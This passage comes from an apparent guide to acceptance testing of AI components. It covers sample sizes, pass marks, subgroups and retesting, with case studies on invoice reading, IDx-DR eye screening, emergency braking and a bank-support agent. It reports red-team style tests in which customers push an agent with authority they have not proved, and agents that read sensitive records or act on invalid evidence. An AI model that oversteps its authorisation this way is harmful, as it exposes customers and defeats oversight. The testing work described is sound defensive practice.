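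The results can also reveal a missing condition. If B reads most clear German invoices in euros correctly but fails on a cluster of them, the tester should look at what the failures have in common. They might all come from a supplier that prints last month's balance beside the new total. The tester can then add "other amounts near the total" to the list and check how often that condition occurs. This uses Wiesbrock's rule about equal failure rates within a class to diagnose gaps in the list.

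Both methods will probably miss a condition that is rare and not on the list. A fault that affects one invoice in 5,000 will probably not appear in a sample of 400. A sample of past invoices also can't include conditions that don't exist yet, such as a new invoice format next year.

### Language tasks

Operating conditions are much harder to list for an assistant that answers customers' questions. The tester can write down the language, the length of the message and the product concerned. But what a customer wants, how much they leave unsaid and what they wrongly assume don't divide neatly into three or four values. Teams can use records of real conversations to build a rough substitute for the list.

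Usage logs are the closest equivalent to a random sample of the requests an AI system will receive. The tester draws past conversations at random, removes personal details and has people write the expected response to each one. Logs are biased because they contain only what people asked the existing service. Customers who learn that a chatbot can't handle refunds stop asking it about them, and they may start again when a new assistant arrives. A new product has no logs, so the tester may have to begin with emails or call records from human staff.

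If the logs contain too many conversations to sort by hand, software can group messages with similar meanings into topic clusters, and the tester can treat each cluster as a cell. If 6% of customers ask about changing a delivery address and the test includes no such question, it has a coverage gap. The Good–Turing estimate also works with clusters in place of cells.

But topic clusters don't separate positive from negative cases. "When does the non-compete clause end?" belongs to the same cluster whether or not the customer's contract contains such a clause. A suite could cover every topic without including any questions the assistant should decline, so the tester should check that each important cluster has cases of both kinds.

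Incident records add failures that people noticed, such as complaints, corrected payments and conversations that staff had to take over. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar use of accident reports in vehicle testing. These cases belong in the test because they caused harm before, but testers can't use them to estimate how often failures occur, because people report some failures more than others. They report a wrong payment of 50,000 far more often than one of 12, and they may never notice an invented answer that sounded right.

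## Setting sample sizes and pass marks, and testing again after changes

System B returned a total for 20 of its 200 negative cases, a wrongful output rate of 10%. Another 200 cases chosen in the same way might produce 14 or 27 wrongful outputs. The buyer therefore has to work out how far the true rate could be from 10% before relying on the result.

### How much a clean result proves

The calculation is simplest when a component makes no mistakes. If its true wrongful output rate is $p$, the chance that it withholds output on all of $n$ independent negative cases is

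$$(1-p)^n$$

A component with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of getting through 100 negative cases without a mistake, so a clean result on 100 cases is weak evidence. The tester can choose $n$ so that such a component would get a clean result at most 5% of the time:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

If a component produces no wrongful output on 299 negative cases, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its rate of wrongful output is below 1%. This means that a component with a rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this component has a 95% chance of having a rate below 1%, because that chance also depends on how often similar components have rates that low.

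If the plan allows one failure, the tester adds the probability of exactly one:

$$0.99^n + n \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

The smallest $n$ that satisfies this is 473. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| To show a rate below | Cases if no failures allowed | One failure allowed | Two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
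| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the sample size and the number of failures allowed before the run. Suppose the plan is 299 cases with no failures allowed, but the tester responds to a single failure by extending the test to 473 cases and allowing one. A component with a true failure rate of 1% could then pass at either stage, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

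The rule of three is a shortcut that puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ cases with no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the exact version to safety tests, where a failure is a harmful response. No failures in 520 prompts shows a rate below 0.57%, and none in 2,100 shows a rate below 0.14%. But a model that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving no harmful responses to the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT. Ruling out a rate that high takes 2,995 prompts with no failures.

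NIST guidance, as Executive Gov describes it, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. If the tester deliberately wrote negative cases close to the boundary, the measured error rate applies to cases of that difficulty, and the error rate in use may be lower.

Grading errors also weaken the result. If a judge model catches only 72% of the answers a contract assistant should have withheld, 299 clean verdicts show that the true rate of such answers is below about 1.4%, not 1%.

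### From an interval to a pass mark

When there are failures, the tester can calculate an exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval. For System B's 20 failures in 200 cases, the 95% interval for the wrongful output rate runs from about 6% to 15%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the chance of 20 or more failures would be 2.5%. If it were at the upper end, the chance of 20 or fewer would be 2.5%.

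A pass mark converts the highest failure rate the buyer will accept into a maximum number of test failures. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying a system only if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the acceptable limit. Statistics can't determine that limit. The paper compares the limit to aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which came from decades of expert discussion and public commitment.

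Suppose the invoice buyer set three limits before the run. For each limit, the tester finds the largest number N such that a component exactly at the limit would have N or fewer failures at most 5% of the time.

| Measure | Limit | Cases | Most failures allowed | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful output | 15% | 200 negative | 21 | 20 |
| Wrong totals | 5% | 400 positive | 12 | 12 |
| Over-withholding | 20% | 400 positive | 66 | 48 |

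B passes all three, though only just on the first two. (A component exactly at all three limits would still cost less than no automation.)

A strict pass mark can also reject a good component. If B's true wrongful output rate is 10%, it has about a 65% chance of staying within 21 failures. With 400 negative cases and a pass mark set the same way, its chance would be about 90%. Wiesbrock and Großmann likewise plan for both errors, rejecting a system that meets its quality claim and accepting one that doesn't. In their example, a developer claims a failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point. Even with a 20% risk of each error, checking this claim takes at least 9,326 tests, at most 513 of which may fail. If a buyer can't run that many cases, the limit has to be further from the rate they expect.

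### Why the two kinds of case need separate marks

If the buyer had required only that 90% of the 600 results be correct, a component that read every legible invoice correctly but returned made-up totals for 60 of the 200 negative ones would have passed, despite a wrongful output rate of 30%.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that with any weighted average, one system can score higher overall than another and still be worse on the measure that matters most. Lonkar proposes setting a separate limit for each critical kind of error, such as wrong amounts or missing minus signs. An average can then rank only the systems that meet every limit. The framework is theoretical, and Lonkar hasn't tested it on real documents.

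Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, found a large gap of this kind in 13 models working as agents on industrial data. Before an analysis, the agent checks a condition, such as whether a measuring gauge is reliable, and should continue only if the condition holds. The tasks come in matched versions, so that the same check passes on one version's data and fails on another's. The agents made the right decision 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should have stopped. Because continuing was correct in 146 of the 198 matched decisions, a pooled score would have been about 73%. The 19% is a harsh measure because it counts any forbidden calculation as a failure, even if the agent's report leaves it out. Experts who read reports from 11 of the agents estimated that those agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the decisions where they should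 have stopped.

### Important subgroups

A system can pass overall and still fail on one group of cases. Suppose 50 of the 200 negative cases are phone photographs and the rest are scans, and 15 of B's 20 wrongful outputs are on photographs. B's wrongful output rate is then about 3% on scans and 30% on photographs. The interval for photographs runs from about 18% to 45%, entirely above the buyer's 15% limit. The buyer might accept B for scans and send photographs to a clerk.

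A group should have its own pass mark if errors in it are more serious, if they fall on particular people, or if the buyer could exclude the group from use. Each separate pass mark requires more cases, because a group needs as many as a whole test would for the same limit and confidence. Showing that the wrongful output rate is below 1% for each of three capture methods takes 3 × 299 = 897 clean cases instead of 299.

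The tester may also have to allow for the number of groups. If the buyer will accept the component only when every group passes, no correction is needed, because a component that breaks one group's limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test. If the buyer instead approves groups one by one, each approval is another chance of a mistake. Lonkar warns that many separate 95% limits don't give 95% confidence in all of them together. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups. With three capture methods, each needs 408 clean cases, or 1,224 in total.

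In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated sample sizes for testing systems that can withhold output. Their test must show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of a system's outputs are correct, and a system whose outputs are 95% correct must have an 80% chance of passing. One group needs 179 outputs, while fifty groups need 450 each, or 22,500 altogether. If only 91% of the outputs are correct, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. Accuracy close to the 90% limit therefore adds far more to the sample size than having many groups does. These figures count only cases where the system produced output, so a system that often withholds it needs more test cases.

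Testing more groups also makes it more likely that at least one fails by chance. A component with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent marks has only a 36% chance of passing them all. If a group fails, the plan can allow a second attempt on fresh cases, with the 5% risk divided between the two attempts.

Similar false alarms appear when a tester searches the results for weak groups. If 100 groups have the same true rate, about five will look significantly worse than the rest at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison made, including those the user doesn't report. One of its methods, Holm's, tests the most significant difference at 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next at 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a difference is not significant. If a group looks weak only before the correction,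 that is a reason to collect more cases from it, not to reject the component.

### Cases that aren't independent

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the tester made B's 200 negative cases from 20 invoice templates, with ten variants of each that differ only in the supplier's name and the amounts. If B handles all ten variants of a template in the same way, the 20 failures amount to two failed templates out of 20. The rate is still 10%, but the interval now runs from about 1% to 32%.

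Real variants usually fall between identical and independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a clustered standard error, which widens the uncertainty according to how similar the results within each group are. The clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. According to work cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

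The tester can record which template, supplier or original file each case came from, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups of cases with the same source instead of single cases. A test with one case from each of 200 templates is better than a test with ten cases from each of 20.

The two cases in a matched pair are dependent by design because they use the same invoice, so the tester should analyse them as a pair. Suppose that, in a set of 100 pairs, a component returns totals for 95 of the positive cases and 15 of the negative ones. It could have handled 80 to 85 pairs correctly, depending on how many pairs contain both kinds of failure. The tester has to count the correct pairs directly, and the sample size for that count is 100, not 200.

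### Systems that vary between runs

If a component can respond differently each time, the tester has to decide whether the average rate matters or whether every run has to succeed. Anthropic calls the chance that all $k$ runs succeed pass^k. If each run succeeds 75% of the time, the chance that three in a row succeed is

$$0.75^3 \approx 42\%$$

The average is the right measure for an invoice that the component reads once. But if a user can repeat a question until an assistant answers, withholding most of the time isn't enough. An assistant that withholds on 90% of runs has only a 35% chance of withholding ten times in a row.

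The tester should measure pass^k directly, because the average alone doesn't determine it. If a component always withholds on half the negative cases and withholds half the time on the others, its average is also 75%, but it withholds on all three runs in about 56% of cases.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. The tasks solved on only some runs are useful to a buyer because the agent can get them right. A more capable agent may not have many fewer of these tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability, which includes consistency between runs, improved much less than accuracy.

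Repeated runs can't replace additional cases. Running 100 cases three times gives a better estimate for each of those cases but doesn't show how the component handles other invoices. In Miller's example, running each question a second time reduces the variance of the overall score by a third, but unlimited runs could reduce it by only two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its responses vary, just to get steadier results. The test should use the same temperature as the deployed component.

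### Fixing the pass mark before the test

If the buyer sets the limit after seeing the results, their opinion of the supplier or a tight budget will probably influence whether they accept 20 wrongful outputs. Lonkar requires the buyer to fix the limits, the severity of each error and the statistical method in advance. If no confidence threshold meets all the limits, the component isn't qualified to work without human review, and the buyer must not relax a limit to qualify it.

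Tuning on the test cases causes the same problem but is harder to notice. A component with a true wrongful output rate of 15% has about a 4% chance of passing with 21 or fewer failures. If the supplier tries 20 prompts with that same rate and submits the best result, the chance that at least one passes could be more than half. The chance would be lower if the prompts fail on the same cases, but still well above 4%. The selected prompt would do worse on new invoices.

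Testers also need to define the groups in advance. Priye and colleagues require the tester to settle how the system scores its confidence, how the cases divide into groups, the order in which to try thresholds, and the population the cases come from before drawing the test sample. *Statement 26* requires agencies to keep formal test data separate from development data, and suggests designing the test cases before building the system.

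A buyer can divide the cases into three sets. The supplier can see the first and tune the component on it. The buyer withholds the other two, using the second for the acceptance test and the third to test a later version. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network for AI evaluation, recommends keeping questions or answers private. NIST now runs a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

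When a component fails, the buyer has to tell the supplier enough to fix the problem, for example that the component invents totals for cropped photographs. If the buyer hands over the 15 photographs, the supplier could fix only those, so any case the supplier has seen should move to the first set.

### Testing again after a change

Lonkar treats any change to the model, prompt, image preparation, number formatting, checks or confidence threshold as a new version that has to qualify again.

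A test after a change needs both kinds of case, because the change can improve results on one kind and worsen them on the other. When Peng and colleagues told agents that stopping was allowed, the top-ranked agent's rate of correct decisions rose from 23% to 79% in cases where it should not have continued, but fell from 82% to 67% in cases where it should have. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% on the first kind and stayed at 81% on the second. A model update can have the opposite effect and make a component more accurate but less likely to withhold output, as reasoning training often does.

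Running both versions on the same cases makes a real change easier to detect. Suppose an updated B returns totals for 30 of the 200 negative cases, up from 20. If the two versions were tested on separate samples, chance could easily explain the difference. If they were tested on the same cases, the tester might find that the update fails 12 cases the old version passed and passes 2 the old version failed. If neither version were better, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

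Some case results will change between runs only because the component's output varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a comparison of two samples from the same model, where any difference must be due to chance. A tester can similarly run the old version twice to see how much its results vary. The paper's method also sets in advance the largest difference that still counts as equivalent. Without such a limit, a small test that finds no significant change could be mistaken for proof that nothing has got worse.

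The old cases are good for this comparison, but the supplier may have learned from them, so the pass mark should apply to fresh cases from the sealed reserve.

### Negative cases that expire

A negative case can become positive even if its wording stays the same. "Has the supplier raised its prices since the contract was signed?" is a negative case for an assistant that sees only the contract. If the buyer later lets the assistant search the supplier's current price list, the assistant should answer. Questions about recent events can also become positive cases when the model is replaced with one trained on later data.

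If nobody updates the label, a correct answer to the expired case counts as a failure. The supplier might then make the component withhold answers that users need.

The tester can prevent this by recording why each case is negative, such as "no access to price lists", and what would change that. When the component gains a new source, the tester can then find and review the affected cases. A better model alone doesn't change a label, so a cropped invoice remains a negative case even if a newer model guesses its total correctly. If the component can fetch the complete invoice from the supplier's website, the buyer has to decide whether it should, and rewrite the requirement before anyone relabels the case.

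Positive cases can also expire. A question about the current tax rate needs a new expected answer when the rate changes, and it becomes a negative case if the assistant's only source is out of date.

### What rejection logs show

A component's results can drift without an update because its inputs change. At the rates in the test, B should return "no result" for about 159 invoices in a week with 1,000. Chance alone would rarely push that number below about 125 or above about 195, although a large batch from one supplier could.

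A rise might mean that suppliers are sending worse photographs, or that a new layout makes B withhold output too often. A fall might mean that the photographs have improved, or that B has started to give output it should withhold. A fall is easier to miss, because clerks have less work and nobody complains until wrong payments turn up. Lonkar says that changes like these can trigger a review but can't establish accuracy, which requires regular audits with correct labels.

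Clerks can supply half of those labels in their normal work by recording whether each rejected invoice had a legible total. Wrongful output is harder to find. For 10,000 invoices, B would return 8,410 totals, only about 50 of them for negative invoices. A random audit of 300 totals would include about two of those 50. The tester therefore needs to run a set of known negative cases regularly, even when nothing seems to have changed.

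### Which cases to rerun, renew and retire

| What has changed | Rerun | Renew or retire |
|---|---|---|
| The model, prompt or confidence threshold | Positive and negative cases, including past failures and matched pairs | Use fresh sealed cases for the pass mark |
| The inputs, such as a new invoice layout | Cases for the groups affected | Add recent examples of both kinds, and update each group's share of use |
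| The information available to the component | Negative cases whose label depends on missing information | Relabel or retire those that now call for an answer |
| The operating conditions | Cases near the old and new limits | Relabel cases that have moved inside or outside the limits |

A case that every version passes can still be worth keeping. Anthropic moves such cases into a regression suite, which a team reruns to check that a system can still do what it did before, and expects a pass rate close to 100%. These cases no longer help the tester choose between two good components, so the acceptance test also needs harder ones. The tester can retire near-duplicates, since a tenth variant of one template adds little. The tester can also retire cases that can no longer occur, such as phone photographs if the upload page now blocks them.

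## Acceptance tests in medical imaging, emergency braking and customer support

Positive and negative cases are seldom as neatly separated in real acceptance tests as in the invoice example. In eye screening, negative cases arise unplanned whenever a photograph is too dark or blurred to read. For emergency braking, regulators write some negative cases into law. In customer support, the company that builds the assistant usually has to come up with them itself.

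### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness if untreated. IDx-DR checks for it in four photographs, two of each eye. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the result. Its maker now calls it LumineticsCore, according to the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*.

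The software first checks the photographs' focus, exposure, colour balance and how much of the retina they show. If the photographs pass, a second algorithm reports whether it detected more than mild disease. If they fail, the output is "insufficient quality". As with scans for tumours, a readable photograph of a healthy eye is a positive case, and a set of photographs too poor for any diagnosis is a negative one.

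Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no known retinopathy at 10 primary care offices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the system after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same patients, and experts graded these without seeing the system's output. IDx, the system's maker, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and withheld the images and results from IDx until the end.

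The targets were for the system to flag 85% of people with more than mild disease (sensitivity) and clear 82.5% of the others (specificity). The table covers the 852 people with a complete expert grading.

| Expert grading | "Detected" | "Not detected" | "Insufficient quality" |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (208 people) | 173 | 25 | 10 |
| No disease or mild disease (644 people) | 65 | 556 | 23 |

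Among the people who received a diagnosis, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. Both are estimates from a statistical model, and the specificity estimate corrects for the extra high-risk patients whom the team recruited to find enough disease. The raw figures were 87.4% and 89.5%. Both estimates exceeded their targets, but the formal test only had to rule out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial doesn't establish that true sensitivity is above the 85% target.

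Another 40 people lacked a complete expert grading. The researchers calculated that if the system had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would fall to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, still above the lower bar. This is a good way to treat missing labels, because excluding these people can make a system look more accurate than it is if their cases were the difficult ones.

The system gave a diagnosis to 819 of the 852 people, or 96.1%. The trial's term for this is "imageability", but it is an answer rate that can't show whether the system withheld output from the right people. Nobody judged whether the 33 rejected sets of photographs were unreadable, since the experts graded those patients from separate, better pictures. The trial also included no photographs known to be unreadable, so it has no wrongful output rate. Some of the 25 missed cases may have come from pictures that should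 have failed the quality check.

Ten of the 33 people without a diagnosis had more than mild disease. If "insufficient quality" always leads to an eye examination, 183 of the 208 people with more than mild disease reach a specialist, or 88%. If it never does, 173 reach one, or 83%. The clinic's follow-up changes that share by almost five percentage points, more than the margin by which the system beat its sensitivity target.

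The trial also shows how a correct result could mislead a patient. Six of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, got "not detected", as did 13 of 26 people with changes that can point to macular degeneration, another eye disease. The trial wasn't designed to measure this, and "not detected" may have been right for diabetic retinopathy. But a patient could easily take it to mean that their eyes are healthy, so the requirement should specify how the result is worded.

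### The same system without second attempts

The 96.1% figure depended on a procedure that allowed repeated attempts. Staff had up to three attempts to take photographs that the software would accept. If those failed, they gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and made up to three more attempts. Only 64.7% of participants had acceptable photographs on the first attempt, and 23.6% needed the drops.

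In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. To imitate a busy clinic, they didn't use pupil-dilating drops or retake photographs after the software had rejected a set. Staff couldn't obtain photographs from 92 patients, and IDx-DR rejected the photographs of another 228. Only the remaining 555 patients (63.4%) received a diagnosis.

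That is close to the first-attempt figure in the American trial. The hospital's patients were different, and many already had advanced disease, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that second attempts and eye drops account for much of the gap between 63% and 96%. A clinic that buys the system because of the trial results but skips those steps is using a different system from the one the trial tested.

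Hunfeld and colleagues also had ophthalmologists grade the photographs that IDx-DR received, which fills the gap in the earlier trial. For 5.1% of the 783 patients with photographs, the ophthalmologist could read a set that the software had rejected. For 2.8%, the software gave a diagnosis from a set that the ophthalmologist found unreadable.

| Ophthalmologist's view of the photographs | IDx-DR gave a diagnosis | IDx-DR withheld |
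|---|---|---|
| Readable (about 573 patients) | 533 | 40 |
| Unreadable (about 210 patients) | 22 | 188 |

The over-withholding rate was therefore about 7% and the wrongful output rate about 10%. Both figures are rough because only one ophthalmologist graded each set. By these estimates, about 188 of the 228 rejections were correct, so a less cautious quality check could have recovered about 40 patients. Better photographs could have helped up to 280, including the 92 who had no photographs.

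Training made a large difference to the photographs. One participating medical student had 46.9% of the photo sets rejected on the first day and none on the fourth. After a 196-day break during the pandemic, the rejection rate rose to 18.8%. An acceptance test would miss this pattern if it used only experienced photographers or ended after the first week.

Patients who received no diagnosis were older on average. Their mean age was 61 if the software rejected their photographs and 64 if they had no photographs, compared with 46 for patients who received a diagnosis. Cataracts and small pupils, both more common in older people, also made rejection more likely. Staff failed to obtain photographs from 37% of the 63 patients with severe disease in the left eye. The people who most needed a result were often the hardest to photograph, which is a strong reason to set a separate pass mark for over-withholding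 in older patients.

The system also reported more severe disease than a full eye examination did in 41.0% of the patients it graded, and less severe disease in 4.8%. Hunfeld and colleagues consider overestimating severity the safer error for screening, but conclude that a doctor should still supervise the system.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Google's system for the same disease showed how rejections can disrupt a clinic. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs. Its developers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid guesses based on poor images, but most of the clinics couldn't darken a room, and pupils stay small in bright light.

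Before the system arrived, a nurse looked at each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Beede and colleagues found that nurses differed in how well they could judge the photographs. With the new system, patients whose photographs were rejected were referred to a specialist, often at another site on another day, which could mean a long journey and the loss of a day's wages. Nurses became frustrated when the system rejected a photograph they thought looked healthy, and they spent time trying to take a better one.

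Specialists were also scarce. Fudzilla reports about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, or more than 20,000 patients per specialist. Every unnecessary referral took an appointment from someone who might have needed it more.

The rejections may well have been correct, as most of them were in Germany. A laboratory test would have counted them as successes, correctly as far as the software was concerned. The fault was in the requirement, which specified when the system should withhold output but made referral, the most burdensome option, the next step for every rejected photograph. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* reports that the team later had eye specialists review rejected photographs before anyone referred the patient. This made withholding output less burdensome without changing the model.

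A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patents between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%. That figure combines patients who had disease, had poor eyesight or had photographs the system couldn't grade, so it doesn't show how many were referred only because of a bad photograph. A test report should count referrals for each reason separately.

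### What the medical guidance asks for

In May 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) adopted guidance on imaging AI that it had developed with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The guidance, *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, defines local acceptance testing as checking that a model meets the expectations of the practice that will use it. The practice can test the model in a separate environment or after giving it to a small number of users.

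Local experts should evaluate the system on local data, after agreeing on what performance is acceptable for the patient groups and types of examination involved. This is the main lesson of the German study. A hospital that tested IDx-DR on its own patients, with its own staff and its own rules about eye drops, would have found the 63% figure before relying on the 96% figure.

The guidance is weaker on withholding. It "encourages" but doesn't require manufacturers to report whether the model processed or rejected an input, and to give the reason, such as poor image quality or an unsupported file format. It also doesn't tell practices to test inputs that the model should reject. A buyer who wants reason codes will have to require them in the contract. The document describes itself as an educational tool, not a legal standard.

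One of its recommendations is that only people who can judge whether the output is right should use the technology. This fits autonomous screening badly. Primary care offices buy IDx-DR because the staff who operate it usually can't judge its output. Those staff depend on the quality check to stop a bad photograph, so the check's wrongful output rate matters more there than in a radiology department, where a specialist sees the same image.

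The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises hospitals on the medical use of radiation. Its *Clinical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medical Imaging and Radiotherapy* (2026) tells medical physicists to find out how a system handles erroneous input, low-quality input and input outside its intended use. It adds that they may need to build a dataset for this, which would be a set of negative cases, though the guide doesn't use that term. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Physics* (2023) didn't mention such input in its list of acceptance tasks.

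The 2026 guide divides the work into two stages. In "acceptance", the hospital uses the manufacturer's data to check the installed system against the manufacturer's specifications. In "commissioning", it uses its own data and staff to check that the system suits its needs. A buyer's acceptance test needs both stages. The commissioning data should span different scanners, patient groups, clinical settings, levels of difficulty and users, and should exclude every patient whose data the hospital used in the first stage.

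The IAEA says it is difficult to set clear criteria for the size of the dataset, and suggests that a hospital might collect about a year of past cases for some systems. Those cases will include few unreadable images if staff deleted such images at the time, so the hospital may have to start saving them. The guide also warns that automatic monitoring can stop working without anyone noticing. Staff should therefore regularly test the monitor with data designed to set off an alarm, which is the same idea as running known negative cases on a schedule.

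In *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) ask researchers who publish a clinical trial to state which input data they excluded and how they handled poor-quality or missing data. Readers can then see whether a high accuracy figure leaves out the difficult photographs.

### When a car must not brake

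An emergency braking system that brakes for no reason can cause a rear-end crash. A car may travel for years without needing to brake by itself, so almost every situation it encounters is a negative case, where the system should not brake.

The US standard FMVSS 127, which the road safety agency NHTSA adopted in 2024, includes two tests for unnecessary automatic braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, which can return a strong radar signal. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car travels at 80 km/h in both tests, and the system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking (1 g is the acceleration of a falling object). Braking below this limit does not count as output, so a system that briefly touches the brakes can still pass.

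NHTSA described the two tests as a baseline that can't rule out false braking in other situations. For example, a system could pass both and still brake for a shadow under a bridge. The agency gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. In January 2025, the industry's main trade association asked a court to overturn the standard. The dates or limits may have changed since, so they are worth checking before planning a test against it.

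UN Regulation 152, in force since 2020, requires makers to design emergency braking systems to avoid braking when no collision is imminent. The European Union relies on the regulation for the emergency braking it now requires in new cars. The approval authority's assessment includes ordinary scenes that might confuse the system, such as turning at a junction in front of a stopped oncoming car. This approach can cover more of what happens on the road than the US test, which gives every maker the same two scenes and a number to meet, but it leaves more to the assessors' judgement.

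### The SMIRK safety case

Carmakers rarely publish their test evidence, so Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*) built a pedestrian braking system called SMIRK that runs only in a simulator. They published the software and its complete safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, the car is about to hit a pedestrian, so the requirement covers both positive and negative cases.

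Borg and colleagues kept the operating conditions as narrow as they could, with a single pedestrian on a straight country road in daylight and clear weather, but the safety case still needed 34 pieces of evidence. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that starts with the safety requirements, then covers the data, model training and model testing, and ends with tests of the whole system. The data for the final model test must not have influenced training.

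SMIRK finds pedestrians with YOLO, a widely used model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each a confidence score. SMIRK then checks for objects unlike those in the training data, using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar images. If the rebuilt image differs a lot from the original, the object is probably unfamiliar, and SMIRK doesn't brake for it. This check is separate from YOLO's confidence score, which can be high even for an object unlike any in the training data.

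If this kind of check accepts an unfamiliar object, the car may brake for a traffic cone, and if it rejects a pedestrian because of an unusual coat, the car may hit someone. A tester therefore needs pedestrians of unusual appearance as positive cases and objects that aren't pedestrians as negative cases.

Borg and colleagues ran the complete system in the simulator because tests on individual images can't reveal every safety problem. A false detection might last for one frame and never trigger the brakes, while a detection that arrives half a second late could be scored as fully correct in an image test. They conclude that the evidence for the learned component is sufficient within the stated conditions.

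Their most useful warning is that a simulator particularly limits the validity of negative examples. The team could model a pedestrian fairly well, but used simple shapes such as cubes and spheres for objects that shouldn't trigger braking. Real roads have statues, bins, shadows and pictures of people on the sides of buses, and ignoring a floating cube is little evidence that a system will ignore any of these. Makers that test in simulation should therefore take their negative cases from recorded drives, even if their positive cases are synthetic.

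To choose between trained versions of the model, the team also needed a formula to score each one, and they had to decide how much a missed pedestrian should count relative to a false alarm. This weighting is another form of the cost ratio from the invoice example. Borg and colleagues recommend that the whole team agree on it, since otherwise the engineer who writes the formula makes the choice alone.

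### A bank-support agent

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* (August 2026) describes tests of an AI agent that answers bank customers and can look up or change their records. The article promotes two free Microsoft tools. ASSERT writes test conversations from a written requirement and runs them, and ACS enforces rules while the agent works. The agent is a demonstration and the customers are synthetic, so the figures don't show how often similar agents fail at a real bank.

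In each test, Microsoft measured how often the agent did something forbidden and how often it failed to do something permitted, for example by refusing a legitimate request. The second measure is slightly broader than over-withholding because it can also include mistakes such as passing a simple request to a person.

The first requirement was that nobody may read or change the records of a sensitive customer, such as a VIP, without verified authorisation. The agent already had a working check for this, but the developers had written it for deposit accounts, and the loan, brokerage and client-record services added later never called it. Tests of deposit accounts alone would have passed every time. ASSERT found the gap because it varied the service, the type of request and the pressure from the customer. In coverage terms, "service" was a condition with several values, and the earlier tests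 had covered only one.

The second requirement concerned customers who claim an authority they haven't proved and push the agent to act on it. No field in the record distinguishes such a request from an honest one, so a fixed rule can't catch it. The original agent's prompt already stated that proving your identity doesn't prove what you're allowed to do, and the agent searched for suspicious keywords.

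For each requirement, Microsoft used the same frozen cases to test the original agent, a version with a stricter prompt and a version with a control outside the model.

| Test | Version | Forbidden behaviour | Permitted behaviour that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive records (72 prompts) | Original | 8% | 0% |
| | Stricter prompt | 6% | 0% |
| | Rule in code | 0% | 0% |
| Unproved authority (120 cases) | Original | Not stated in the text | 27% |
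| | Stricter prompt | 0% | 47% |
| | Separate classifier | 0% | 27% |

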